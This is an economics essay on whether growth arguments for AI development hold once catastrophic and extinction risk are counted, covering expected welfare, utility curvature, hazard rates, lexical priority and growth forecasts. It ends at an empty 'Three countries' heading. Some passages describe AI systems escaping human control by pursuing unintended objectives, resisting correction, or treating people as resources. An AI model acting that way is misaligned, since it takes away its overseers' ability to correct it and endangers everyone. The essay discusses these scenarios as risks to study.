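# Whether economic arguments for AI development hold when catastrophic risk is counted

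## The two arguments and the economic terms needed to weigh them

Governments argue that developing artificial intelligence (AI) will raise economic output, and that a country that holds back will end up poorer than its rivals and more dependent on them. Critics respond that if advanced AI could cause a disaster on the scale of a world war or worse, extra output is a poor reason to hurry, because nobody can enjoy it without a functioning society. Weighing these arguments means comparing percentages of national income with lives. Welfare economics, which studies how policies affect people's well-being, has tools for making that comparison, and several economists have applied them to AI since 2023.

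### The claim and the reply

The US President's Council of Economic Advisers made the American version of the claim in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The Council compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised pulled ahead of the rest of the world economically, and asked whether a second such split is coming. It concluded that AI could "significantly increase the GDP of countries that embrace it". GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces in a year.

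Officials in countries behind the leaders make the argument more urgently. "We cannot afford to slow down the pace of AI development," South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote in a September 2026 post, according to The Korea Times's *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026). He argued that a leading country can adjust its pace, but one that must catch up and create markets at the same time cannot. He expects the gap between countries with frontier models (the most capable at any given time) and those without them to spread from technology into industry, national security and future growth. Japan's digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, warned in June that his country must press ahead or become an "AI colony", according to AsiaOne's *Japan could end up an 'AI colony' if it falls behind*. He was defending a bill that would let developers train models on people's medical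 and criminal records without their consent.

"Development" in these statements can mean building AI, which is training the most capable models, or using it, which is adopting models that others have trained. Bae was talking about building, whereas World Bank economists, in *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), tell poorer countries that they can gain a great deal without large models of their own. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has given reasons for both. In September she told the European Parliament that Europe need not develop the frontier technology to draw the greatest value from it, as Soares and Jahangir (2026) reported in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech Ambitions*. At a news conference in Brussels, reported in Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and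 tech sovereignty*, she warned that reliance on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others". The statements are compatible, since the first is about where the value arises and the second about who controls access to it. But they suggest that the case for building rests only partly on productivity and partly on security of supply. The risks differ too, since a hospital that adopts an existing model probably adds little to the dangers critics have in mind, while a company that trains a much more capable one may add a lot.

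A good source for the reply is a May 2026 lecture by Andrew Leigh, an economist who holds office in Australia's Treasury portfolio, available as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh said that an earlier generation of economists had to work out how to manage an economy under stress, and that the present one may have the more basic task of working out "how to ensure that there remains an economy to manage".

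Neither man holds the extreme version of his position. Bae wants safety work to advance alongside the technology, and Leigh takes for granted that progress is good. They disagree about how much danger is worth accepting for a given gain.

The two sides also tend to consider different kinds of AI. The Council of Economic Advisers mostly analyzed "narrow" AI, which does particular tasks, and largely excluded artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do all the intellectual work that people do. The critics worry most about the general kind. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) points out that the gains and dangers are correlated, because the world in which AI raises living standards enormously is also the one in which it seems most likely to threaten human survival. A fair comparison must therefore assume the same level of AI capability when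 estimating benefits and risks.

### Which disasters count

Leigh focuses on two routes to catastrophe. In the first, people lose control of an AI system that pursues an objective different from what they want, competently and independently enough that they can't correct it in time. The system need not be malicious. The second is an engineered pandemic. A natural pathogen that kills its hosts very quickly tends to limit its own spread, but a human designer could combine high lethality with easy transmission. AI may lower the barriers to doing this, because language models widen access to specialist knowledge and biological design tools make the engineering easier.

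War is another possibility, for instance if one state seemed about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI and a rival struck first. Institutions could also collapse or lose control without a war. Leigh describes a government or company whose AI gives it so large an advantage that political correction and international negotiation stop working. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a similar list in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and calls for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

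These disasters differ in how permanent they are. The Black Death killed around one in three Europeans, and Europe recovered. Societies also rebuild after depressions, wars and other pandemics. Most of economics concerns mistakes that a later generation can repair, but extinction leaves no later generation to repair them. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, such as a collapse from which recovery is impossible. *Catastrophic risk* is a broader term for the chance of any disaster that kills a large share of people or ends a functioning society, including an existential catastrophe.

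The critics' phrase about a functioning society covers catastrophes short of extinction as well as extinction itself, while the formal models often include only extinction. In Jones's model, humanity either survives or it does not, with no outcome in which half the population dies and the survivors rebuild. How much worse extinction is than losing half the population depends on whose welfare counts. On a *person-affecting view*, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist, the extra loss is the deaths of the remaining half. Someone who also counts the people who would have been born later will think the extra loss is far larger.

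### Output, welfare and risk

GDP per person is a fair guide to how much people can consume but a weak guide to how well off they are. Economists have long criticized how it treats inequality, unpaid care and environmental damage, and Leigh, in the Australian Treasury lecture, adds that it ignores the risk of permanent collapse. This year's GDP is the same whether the chance of ruin next year is zero or one in twenty.

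It also matters whether a forecast concerns the level of GDP or its growth rate. If AI makes output 5% higher in ten years than it would otherwise have been, that is a one-time gain, whereas faster growth compounds. US income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, which doubles it roughly every 35 years. At 10% a year, the rate Jones assumes to give AI the benefit of the doubt, it would double about every seven years.

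To compare risky choices, economists use *expected welfare*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's welfare multiplied by its probability. Suppose welfare is 100 without advanced AI, 120 if AI is built and goes well, and 0 after extinction. With a 10% chance of extinction, building AI has an expected welfare of 0.9 × 120 = 108, which is more than the 100 from not building it. With a 20% chance, it is only 96. The probability of catastrophe at which the two options have equal expected welfare is called the *break-even risk*, written δ*. In this example it is one in six, or about 17%. Most of the dispute is about how high welfare would be if AI goes well.

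That depends on how quickly money loses its value to people as they get richer. An extra thousand dollars matters a great deal to a poor person and much less to a rich one, as Jones explains in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an account of his work from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. A utility function turns consumption into welfare and captures this effect. The standard one, for consumption per person c, is

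u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

γ (gamma) is the *curvature of utility*, meaning how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth c^(−γ) when consumption is c, so each doubling of consumption cuts the value of the next dollar to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. The table shows how this affects the value of large gains. Today's consumption is set to 1, so a 1% rise is worth about 0.01.

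| Consumption rises to | Gain in utility, γ = 1 | Gain in utility, γ = 2 | Gain in utility, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's level | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.495 |
| 50 times | 3.91 | 0.98 | 0.4998 |
| without limit | no limit | 1 | 0.5 |

When γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. When γ = 2, a fifty-fold rise in consumption provides 98% of the utility that any rise could add. The standard function has *bounded utility* whenever γ is above 1, meaning that no amount of consumption can raise utility above a certain ceiling.

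Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. When γ is above 1, the consumption term is negative, so the formula would rank death above life without a large enough positive constant, ū. This constant represents how good it is to be alive at all, and its size has to come from evidence about how people trade money against the risk of dying.

That evidence usually takes the form of the *value of a statistical life*, which is the amount of money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death. Suppose a thousand people would each pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US policy uses about that figure. It measures how people behave when the risks are small, and doesn't imply that a particular person would accept $10 million to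 be killed.

Jones converts the value of a statistical life into a value per year. A 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left and a statistical life worth $10 million values each year at about $250,000. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of average consumption. He calls this ratio the *value of a year of life*, v(c), and defines it as u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u(c) is the utility of being alive for a year and u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. The denominator is what a year's consumption would be worth if every dollar were valued like the last one. He then chooses ū so that v(c) equals 6 for an average American today.

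Weighing the arguments also requires a *discount rate*, which is how much less welfare counts for each year it is delayed. Economists often discount the future at 3 to 5% a year. Leigh, for the Australian Treasury, thinks this is sensible for streams of income but much less so for lives. At 5% a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five centuries from now.

Leigh's lecture also has a formula that brings these pieces together:

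W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here W is social welfare, E is the expected value, the integral sums over all future times t, and ρ is the discount rate. The last term, S_t, equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. Economic growth raises welfare through c_t, and a recession or recoverable war lowers c_t temporarily. After extinction, S_t stays at 0, so c_t no longer affects welfare.

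### From a yearly hazard to a total probability

Estimates of danger often come as a *hazard rate*: the chance per month or year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The total probability over a period is

1 − exp(−hazard × time).

At a hazard of 1% a year for 40 years, the chance of survival is exp(−0.4) ≈ 0.67, so the probability of catastrophe is about 33%. Multiplying together the 0.99 chance of surviving each of the 40 years gives about the same result. Adding the yearly risks would give 40%, which is too high because a catastrophe in year thirty can happen only if the world has survived the first twenty-nine. Jones uses the 1% as an illustration and calls his hazard figures "completely made up".

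Adding the annual risks instead of compounding them makes little difference when the risks are small. A hazard of 0.1% a year for 40 years gives a total risk of 3.9%, compared with 4% by addition. Mistaking the unit of time causes a much larger error, since 1% a *month* comes to about 11% a year. The formula can also convert a total risk into an annual one. For example, a 10% risk over 40 years is equivalent to a constant hazard of about 0.26% a year.

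A constant hazard suits *state risk*, which accumulates with time spent at a given level of technology, as with each year of living alongside nuclear arsenals. It is a poor fit for *transition risk*, which comes from each advance to a new level. If the danger lies in the advance itself, taking longer to reach it adds no risk of this kind.

### Where the question came from

Economic work on catastrophic risk predates the present boom in AI. Richard Posner, an American judge and scholar of law and economics, published a book on catastrophe in 2004, which Jones counts among the early warnings about AI. Climate economists did much of the later work on how to treat small chances of enormous losses. In 2009 Martin Weitzman argued that such chances can dominate the calculation when the probability distribution has a *fat tail*, meaning that probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme.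 Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck studied disasters more generally and found that they can reduce welfare by far more than the expected loss of consumption suggests, especially when lost lives are counted too. Jones approached the subject through growth theory. In 2016 he argued that when technologies raise incomes but may also kill, a society growing richer might do well to slow its growth or steer research towards saving lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner extended that framework to existential risk in 2020. In 2023 Jones applied the same reasoning to AI, asking under what conditions its rapid progress should continue or stop. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) followed with scenarios that run from explosive growth to human extinction ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe).

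## Stating the decision and testing the claim that survival comes first

Officials who warn about falling behind rarely set out their whole argument. Written as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Countries that develop advanced AI will become much richer than countries that do not.
2. A country that holds back cannot get most of that gain later, or by using models that others have trained.
3. Other countries will go ahead whatever this one does.
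4. The gain is worth more than any danger that the country's own work adds.

Therefore the country should develop AI as fast as it can.

Officials mostly argue for the first three premises and assume the fourth, which is the one critics dispute. The second is also doubtful for many countries. *Why New Zealand needs an AI strategy*, from the country's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, says "Either we embrace AI or risk being left behind." But the strategy it describes is about practical uptake, and New Zealand does not plan to concentrate on building foundation models, the large general models that other products run on. Similarly, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* predicts that the leading AI nations will shape markets, technical standards and the balance of power, but names adoption as the source of the benefits for Canadians.

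### The options

A country has at least six options, some of which it can combine.

- Build at full speed. US President Donald Trump favors this. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.
- Build more slowly. Amodei wants the leading companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, backed him but said that pacing does not mean stopping, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*
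- Build with a safety budget. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he models.
- Build later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to this end. Its authors concede that the treaty would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the US lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.
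- Use other countries' AI, as New Zealand mostly plans to do. This works only if somebody else builds it.
- Never build. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) treats this as a live option for artificial general intelligence. If general intelligence is dangerous by its nature, then giving AI systems the right goals does not settle whether anyone should create them.

Political debate often compares only the first and last of these options. After Amodei asked companies to slow down, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that there could be no moratorium without losing the competitive edge to China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) relays the remark from Reuters. Johnson was rejecting a halt, but Amodei had asked only for a slower pace. The Japanese minister's choice between pressing ahead and becoming an "AI colony", reported by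 AsiaOne, also leaves out a slower pace. Bae's argument in The Korea Times is better in this respect, because he considers that option and gives a reason why a country that is catching up should not slow down.

Leaving out the middle options can change the answer. In the earlier example, never building gave a welfare of 100, and building with a 10% risk of extinction gave 108. Suppose a slower program would produce 115 if it went well, with a 3% risk. Its expected welfare is 0.97 × 115, or about 112, which is higher than both. Critics can make the opposite mistake by comparing full-speed development with a world in which nobody builds dangerous AI, an outcome no single country can choose.

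### Two readings of the survival claim

The critics' reply is that economic value presupposes a functioning society. This could mean two things.

On the *priority reading*, survival comes first in the sense that no economic gain justifies any added risk to it. Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* examines a formal version of this idea that other philosophers had proposed. Each option gets two scores. The first is −1 for a catastrophic outcome and 0 for any other, so an option's expected first score is minus its probability of catastrophe. The second covers ordinary costs and benefits. The rule is to choose the option with the best expected first score and to use the second only to break an exact tie. Philosophers call this *lexical priority* because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only when the first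 letters match. Under this rule, a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk of catastrophe outweighs any amount of prosperity.

On the *conditional reading*, gains count only if humanity survives. Jones applies this in his models by multiplying welfare by the probability of survival. Risk then makes building AI less attractive, but a large enough gain can still justify some risk.

The word "presupposes" supports only the conditional reading, that if one good depends on another, losing the second means losing both. It does not follow that the slightest chance of losing the second outweighs any amount of the first. A salary is worth nothing to a dead person, yet it makes sense to accept the small risk of a fatal crash on the drive to work.

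### Testing the priority reading

People do not seem to give survival absolute priority in their own lives, since they accept slightly more danger for money. Norcross (1998) argues in *Great harms from small benefits grow* that ordinary morality permits such trades on a large scale too. Most people would think it better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five on average. Most would also think it better for those five million to run that risk than for them all to have a day-long headache. Together, these judgments imply that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

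A harder problem for the priority reading is that every option carries some risk. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways an absolute rule could deal with uncertainty. The rule could forbid any action with a nonzero chance of causing the forbidden harm, but almost every action has one. It could apply only when the harm is certain, but then it would almost never apply. Or it could set a threshold, which has its own problems. The two-score rule avoids forbidding everything because it picks the least dangerous option. But two options will almost never have exactly equal risks, so economic benefits would hardly ever affect the decision.

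It is also unclear whether not building AI is the least dangerous option. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out that a society that stops advancing keeps whatever dangers it already has. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

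Some invented figures show how this could make the priority reading favor building AI, contrary to its supporters' position. Suppose that without AI the world faces a hazard of 0.1% a year from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is then exp(−1), or about 37%. Suppose that building AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 5%, but then provides defenses that cut the hazard to 0.01% a year. The chance of lasting 1,000 years becomes 0.95 × exp(−0.1), or about 86%. Not building is safer over 20 years (98% against 95%), but building is safer over any period longer than about 57 years. So in this example, someone who puts long-run survival above everything else would have to build AI, unless a slower route led to the same defenses at less risk.

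The priority reading also needs a sharp definition of catastrophe. Stefánsson gives the example of a government considering a lockdown during a pandemic. It has decided that x patients in intensive care would be a catastrophe, and its experts agree that staying open would lead to at most x − 1. Then an unreliable expert predicts x. Since there is some chance that he is right, no economic benefit can justify staying open, even though one more patient makes little difference to society. Stefánsson argues that if the government makes the boundary vague instead, the rule can lead it to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or leave it with no permissible choice.

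This problem may not apply to extinction, since humanity either dies out or does not, but a functioning society can collapse by degrees. Absolute priority is therefore much easier to defend for preventing extinction than for preserving a functioning society, which is what critics usually say they want to protect.

### What survives of the priority reading

A more moderate version sets a limit on risk and allows ordinary cost-benefit analysis below it. Safety regulators already work this way. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Most AI companies have no equivalent figure. As a stand-in for risk, they use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. A 10% chance of extinction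 over 40 years works out to about 0.26% a year, or 26 times the upper nuclear limit, which applies to accidents far smaller than extinction.

Huemer objects to thresholds because two permitted acts can add up to a forbidden one. Suppose the limit is 1% and two companies each plan a project with a 0.6% risk. Each project passes, but together they carry a risk of almost 1.2%. A regulator could apply the limit to the total, but it would then have to divide the allowance between the companies. Nobody has the authority to do that between countries. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends strict priorities against this kind of criticism and argues that they can still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

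Some economists also want limits. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that gains should not compensate for pushing people below basic thresholds, such as those for health or control over their own lives. Ruan adds that expected benefit is not a sufficient test when losses are severe and irreversible. Ruan leaves the formal version for later work, so the theory does not yet specify what probability of a breach is too high.

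Irreversibility is also a separate reason for caution, because a country that waits can usually still build AI next year, but nobody can undo extinction. This makes waiting more valuable when it is likely to bring better information or safeguards. Irreversibility is a weaker reason never to build AI, and the case for waiting is weaker if, as Bae worries, a lost industrial position is also hard to recover.

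The third defense concerns consent. A construction worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has chosen the risk and receives the money. Most of the people an AI company might endanger have had no such choice. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, notes that many philosophers believe people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right is notoriously hard to define. A right against every risk, for example, would rule out driving. Smith proposes separating how probable a harm is from how abnormal the circumstances would have to be for it to happen. A careful driver kills a pedestrian only if something goes unusually wrong. Under this approach, it would matter whether losing control of an advanced AI system would be a freak accident or the normal result of building something that nobody understands well enough, and experts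 disagree about which it would be.

Public approval could supply some of the missing consent. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was both scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. But a ban also affects people who have not agreed to it, including patients who might die waiting for a treatment that AI could have found. This is partly why the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building advanced AI to risky surgery.

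Finally, extinction may be worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones's models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that this could justify accepting less risk. The survivors of a smaller disaster can rebuild and continue the projects that the dead cared about. This is a good reason to count extinction as a larger loss, but a small enough probability could still make the risk acceptable.

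### Why expected GDP misleads

If the conditional reading is better, multiplying forecast GDP by the chance of survival still gives badly wrong answers. Suppose AI would raise everyone's income by 50% but carries a 10% chance of extinction. With today's income set to 1, expected GDP is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which looks like a 35% improvement.

With γ = 2 in the utility function from the first section, ū has to be 7 for the value of a year of life to be 6 today, so u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Welfare is 6 without AI and 7 − 1/1.5 ≈ 6.33 if AI goes well. Expected welfare with AI is 0.9 × 6.33 = 5.7, which is below 6, so the gamble is not worth taking.

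The table repeats the calculation with less curvature, always keeping a year of life worth six years of consumption today.

| Measure | Without AI | AI goes well | Expected value with 10% extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Welfare, γ = 0 (no curvature) | 6 | 6.5 | 5.85 |
| Welfare, γ = 1 | 6 | 6.41 | 5.76 |
| Welfare, γ = 2 | 6 | 6.33 | 5.70 |

The gamble fails in every row except the first. Most of the error in expected GDP therefore comes from undervaluing life, and only a little from ignoring curvature. Counting extinction as zero income values each lost year of life at only one year's consumption, which makes v equal to 1 instead of 6. Curvature matters much more when the possible gain is many times today's income.

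A related mistake is to multiply only the *gain* by the chance of survival. With γ = 2, the gain is 0.33, and 90% of that is 0.3, which is still positive. But extinction would also destroy the 6 units of welfare that people already have, and a 10% chance of losing those is an expected loss of 0.6. The net effect is an expected loss of 0.3. The critics' slogan understates their case here, because it emphasizes the gains that nobody would enjoy, and the larger expected loss is of the welfare people already have.

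The gamble breaks even at a risk of about 5.3%. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than separate deaths can give extinction a negative score, and a score of −6 would lower the break-even risk to 2.7%.

Income also affects the answer. For someone who consumes half the US average, welfare is 5 without AI and 5.67 if AI raises consumption by 50%. With a 90% chance of survival, expected welfare is 0.9 × 5.67, or 5.1, so that person gains from the same gamble that the average American should refuse. Jones observes that poorer people have more reason to accept such risks, which makes it harder for any one government or company to claim to choose for everyone.

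### Whether growth itself makes AI more dangerous

All these calculations treat the gain and the danger as separate quantities. *Post-growth* economists, who criticize GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries, argue that pursuing the gain increases the danger. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make this case in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They maintain that extra income does little for well-being once people have met their needs, so rich countries would be risking a great deal for a small benefit. They also think a growth-oriented economy is a bad place to develop AI, because competition and profit reward speed over safety. And they fear that a superintelligent system trained to pursue endless growth might come to treat people as resources for its own expansion.

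Their alternative is *satisficing*, which means meeting several separate needs adequately without pushing any one objective to an extreme. They recommend limiting the energy or computing power that AI uses, placing the main AI laboratories under nonprofit or collective ownership, and favoring tools that people direct over agents that make decisions for them.

The point about competition is the most persuasive, and an economist can accept it without opposing growth. A company that gains from moving first while others bear most of the danger has too little reason to be careful. The fear that AI will learn growth as a goal is more speculative, since developers do not train today's models to maximize GDP. O'Neill and colleagues do not estimate how much safer AI would be in a post-growth economy.

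Growth economists have studied a version of the same concern. Growiec and Prettner count the mounting side effects of growth as one route to extinction, and the risk from these side effects rises with consumption. They warn that an advanced AI's values might become fixed before people realize that higher consumption is dangerous.

A growth economist would probably answer that stopping is dangerous too. In Works in Progress' *Securing posterity*, Aschenbrenner writes that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". His model with Trammell explains how this could happen. Technology, A, determines how much people could consume, and policy determines the fraction x that they actually consume, with the rest given up for safety. The hazard rate is

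δ = δ̄ A^α x^β, with β greater than both α and 1, and α above zero.

Better technology raises the hazard, while giving up consumption lowers it. Suppose that α is 1, β is 2 and technology doubles. If society halves x, people consume as much as before, and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)², so it falls by half. Richer societies have more reason to do this, because additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The hazard may therefore rise at first and later fall. The example resembles post-growth policy, since society spends the whole gain from technology on safety.

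The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may well be high. According to the 2024 version, however, faster growth can increase the total danger if policy is bad enough, or if dangerous technologies speed up while protective ones do not. Amodei calls for pacing because he thinks protection is already lagging in AI. Growth and safety can also compete for the same researchers, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains in its account of Jones's earlier work.

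The disagreement is then largely about whether rich societies will buy the safety they can afford. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that they will, citing climate change. Renewable energy is now cheaper than fossil fuels, but vested interests and political obstacles have kept countries burning fossil fuels.

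## Estimating what a country loses by not building AI

Economists' estimates of how much richer advanced AI would make the countries that have it range from less than 1% of extra output over a decade to growth that accelerates without limit. The economic case for speed also assumes that a country that holds back loses most of this gain. That assumption gets less attention, but it matters more for most countries because a country that doesn't build AI can still use it.

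### How much AI could add to growth

The lowest estimates come from adding up tasks. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu divided the economy into tasks and applied Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting that deals with small improvements. Under the theorem, a saving in one activity raises the productivity of the whole economy in proportion to that activity's share of it:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

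Acemoglu assumed that AI would profitably affect roughly 5% of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 0.7% in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labor and capital. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives his exact result as 0.66% over the whole decade.

The answer depends heavily on the two inputs. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that two other economists, Aghion and Bunel, questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a *year*, about ten times his estimate. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used a similar method in 2025 and estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth in the most exposed large economies, such as the United States. The World Bank reports a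 wider range of scenarios for potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain. In advanced economies, potential growth rises from 1.2% a year in the 2020s to 1.3% in the least optimistic scenario and 3.6% in the most optimistic. In emerging and developing economies, the most optimistic scenario raises it only from 4.1% to 4.9%.

These estimates probably leave out substantial gains from AI. Acemoglu relied on experiments with chatbots that are now several generations old, and the formula counts only the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply, which excludes new products and faster science.

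Another family of models asks what happens as machines take over more and more of the list of tasks. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, starts from a 1998 model in which income per person grows at the rate

g = g_A / (1 − α),

where g_A is the growth rate of technology and α is the fraction of tasks that machines perform. If technology improves by 1.33% a year and machines do a third of the tasks, incomes grow at 2%. If machines do two-thirds, growth is 4%, and at nine-tenths it is 13%. The trouble is that history doesn't look like this. Looms, electric motors and computers automated an enormous amount of work, yet US incomes kept growing at about 2% a year.

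Jones and Tonetti explain this with *weak links*. Tasks complement each other, so the ones that improve slowly hold back the rest. The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is one half, a convenient value for illustration, total output Y depends on the output of each task like this:

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ

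Output Y stays below the smallest of the other terms, however large Y₁ becomes. If machines performed some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of spending that had gone to those tasks. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. Output would double if the tasks made up half of spending, and would grow a hundredfold only if they made up 99%. Workers released from the automated tasks would add something by moving to the others, but most of the gain would still come as the last tasks were automated.

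Jones and Tonetti tested the idea on the past by working out where US productivity growth since 1950 came from. Within a given task, machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers did, so automation helped by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in the private business sector up to 2023 would not have happened. To identify which tasks had been automated in each year, they asked ChatGPT's research tool, a step they rightly call "heroic".

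Their forecasts use the same model. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite in around 2060. Nothing in the model stops this acceleration, so in reality some limit outside it, such as energy or land, would have to.

The figures are preliminary and have changed between drafts. In early March, a few weeks before the current version, Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quoted output only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable sometime after 2100. Critics think even the faster scenario is too slow. In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor reports that growth in that scenario reaches 13% by 2040, but he expects at least 30% because he thinks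 automation will come earlier. Most of the dispute is about when machines will be able to do the last few human tasks, and historical data provide little evidence about that.

The most dramatic forecasts come from models in which AI does research. Jones's slides contain a simple version. Let A be the stock of ideas, and suppose that research adds to it at the rate

Ȧ = S × A^φ,

where S is research effort and φ shows whether past discoveries make new ones easier to find (φ above zero) or harder (φ below zero). While people do the research, S grows about as fast as the number of researchers, which keeps growth modest. If machines do all of it, S becomes the stock of machines, and a richer economy can afford more of those. Suppose the stock of machines rises in proportion to A. Then Ȧ is proportional to A^(1+φ), and the growth rate, Ȧ/A, is proportional to A^φ. With φ above zero, growth speeds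 up as ideas accumulate. With φ below zero, it slows down, even though no human researcher is holding it back.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this to many fields, where progress in one can speed up progress in others. Better chips speed up software research, for example, and higher output pays for more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one of their simulations, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. In a review, Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically under almost any assumptions, but that automating research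 alone might not.

For a government, the practical difference between these models is timing. If weak links matter as much as Jones and Tonetti think, the gains from AI will arrive slowly, and a country that waits a few years gives up little. But Jones (2026) points out in the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that while weak links slow the benefits, they may speed up the risks, since breaking one link can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help somebody hack the financial system long before it could double GDP.

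### What the productivity figures show

Experiments have found large gains on particular tasks. In randomized trials collected by the World Bank, customer support agents with an AI assistant produced 15% more, office workers finished simple writing tasks in 40% less time, and programmers finished a coding task in 56% less time. Most of these trials used models from 2022 or 2023.

The gains get smaller as studies cover more of the economy. AI adoption raised labor productivity by 4% on average at 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024. Reports from US finance chiefs imply a gain of 0.8 percentage points in 2025 in finance and high-skill services. For the wider economy, one study of US businesses outside farming put labor productivity in 2026 at 2.2% above a forecast from January 2020 and attributed the difference to AI. Spread over six years, that is about 0.35 points a year, which is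 several times Acemoglu's rate and half of Aghion and Bunel's. This estimate is shaky because a pandemic and a large shift to remote work also came between the forecast and the outcome. The World Bank judges that definitive evidence of AI accelerating growth is hard to find. Ruan cites a labor market study which found that workers took up chatbots quickly, but their earnings and recorded hours barely changed in the first years.

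Small effects so far are consistent with both low and high forecasts. Factories had to change their layouts before they gained much from electricity, and businesses took years to reorganize around computers. Some economists describe a J-curve, in which measured productivity stays low while firms invest in new ways of working, then rises. The small effects are, however, evidence against the idea that countries slow to adopt AI have already lost a great deal.

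Spending on AI infrastructure counts towards GDP as soon as construction starts, whether or not the data centers ever earn back their cost. The largest US AI companies were expected to spend more than $750 billion on it in 2026. Some of that spending also reaches countries that train no frontier models. Goods that go into AI, such as chips and electronics, rose from about 13% of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17% at the end of 2025, and low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of them. China was the largest exporter in that group, followed by Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand.

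### Three countries

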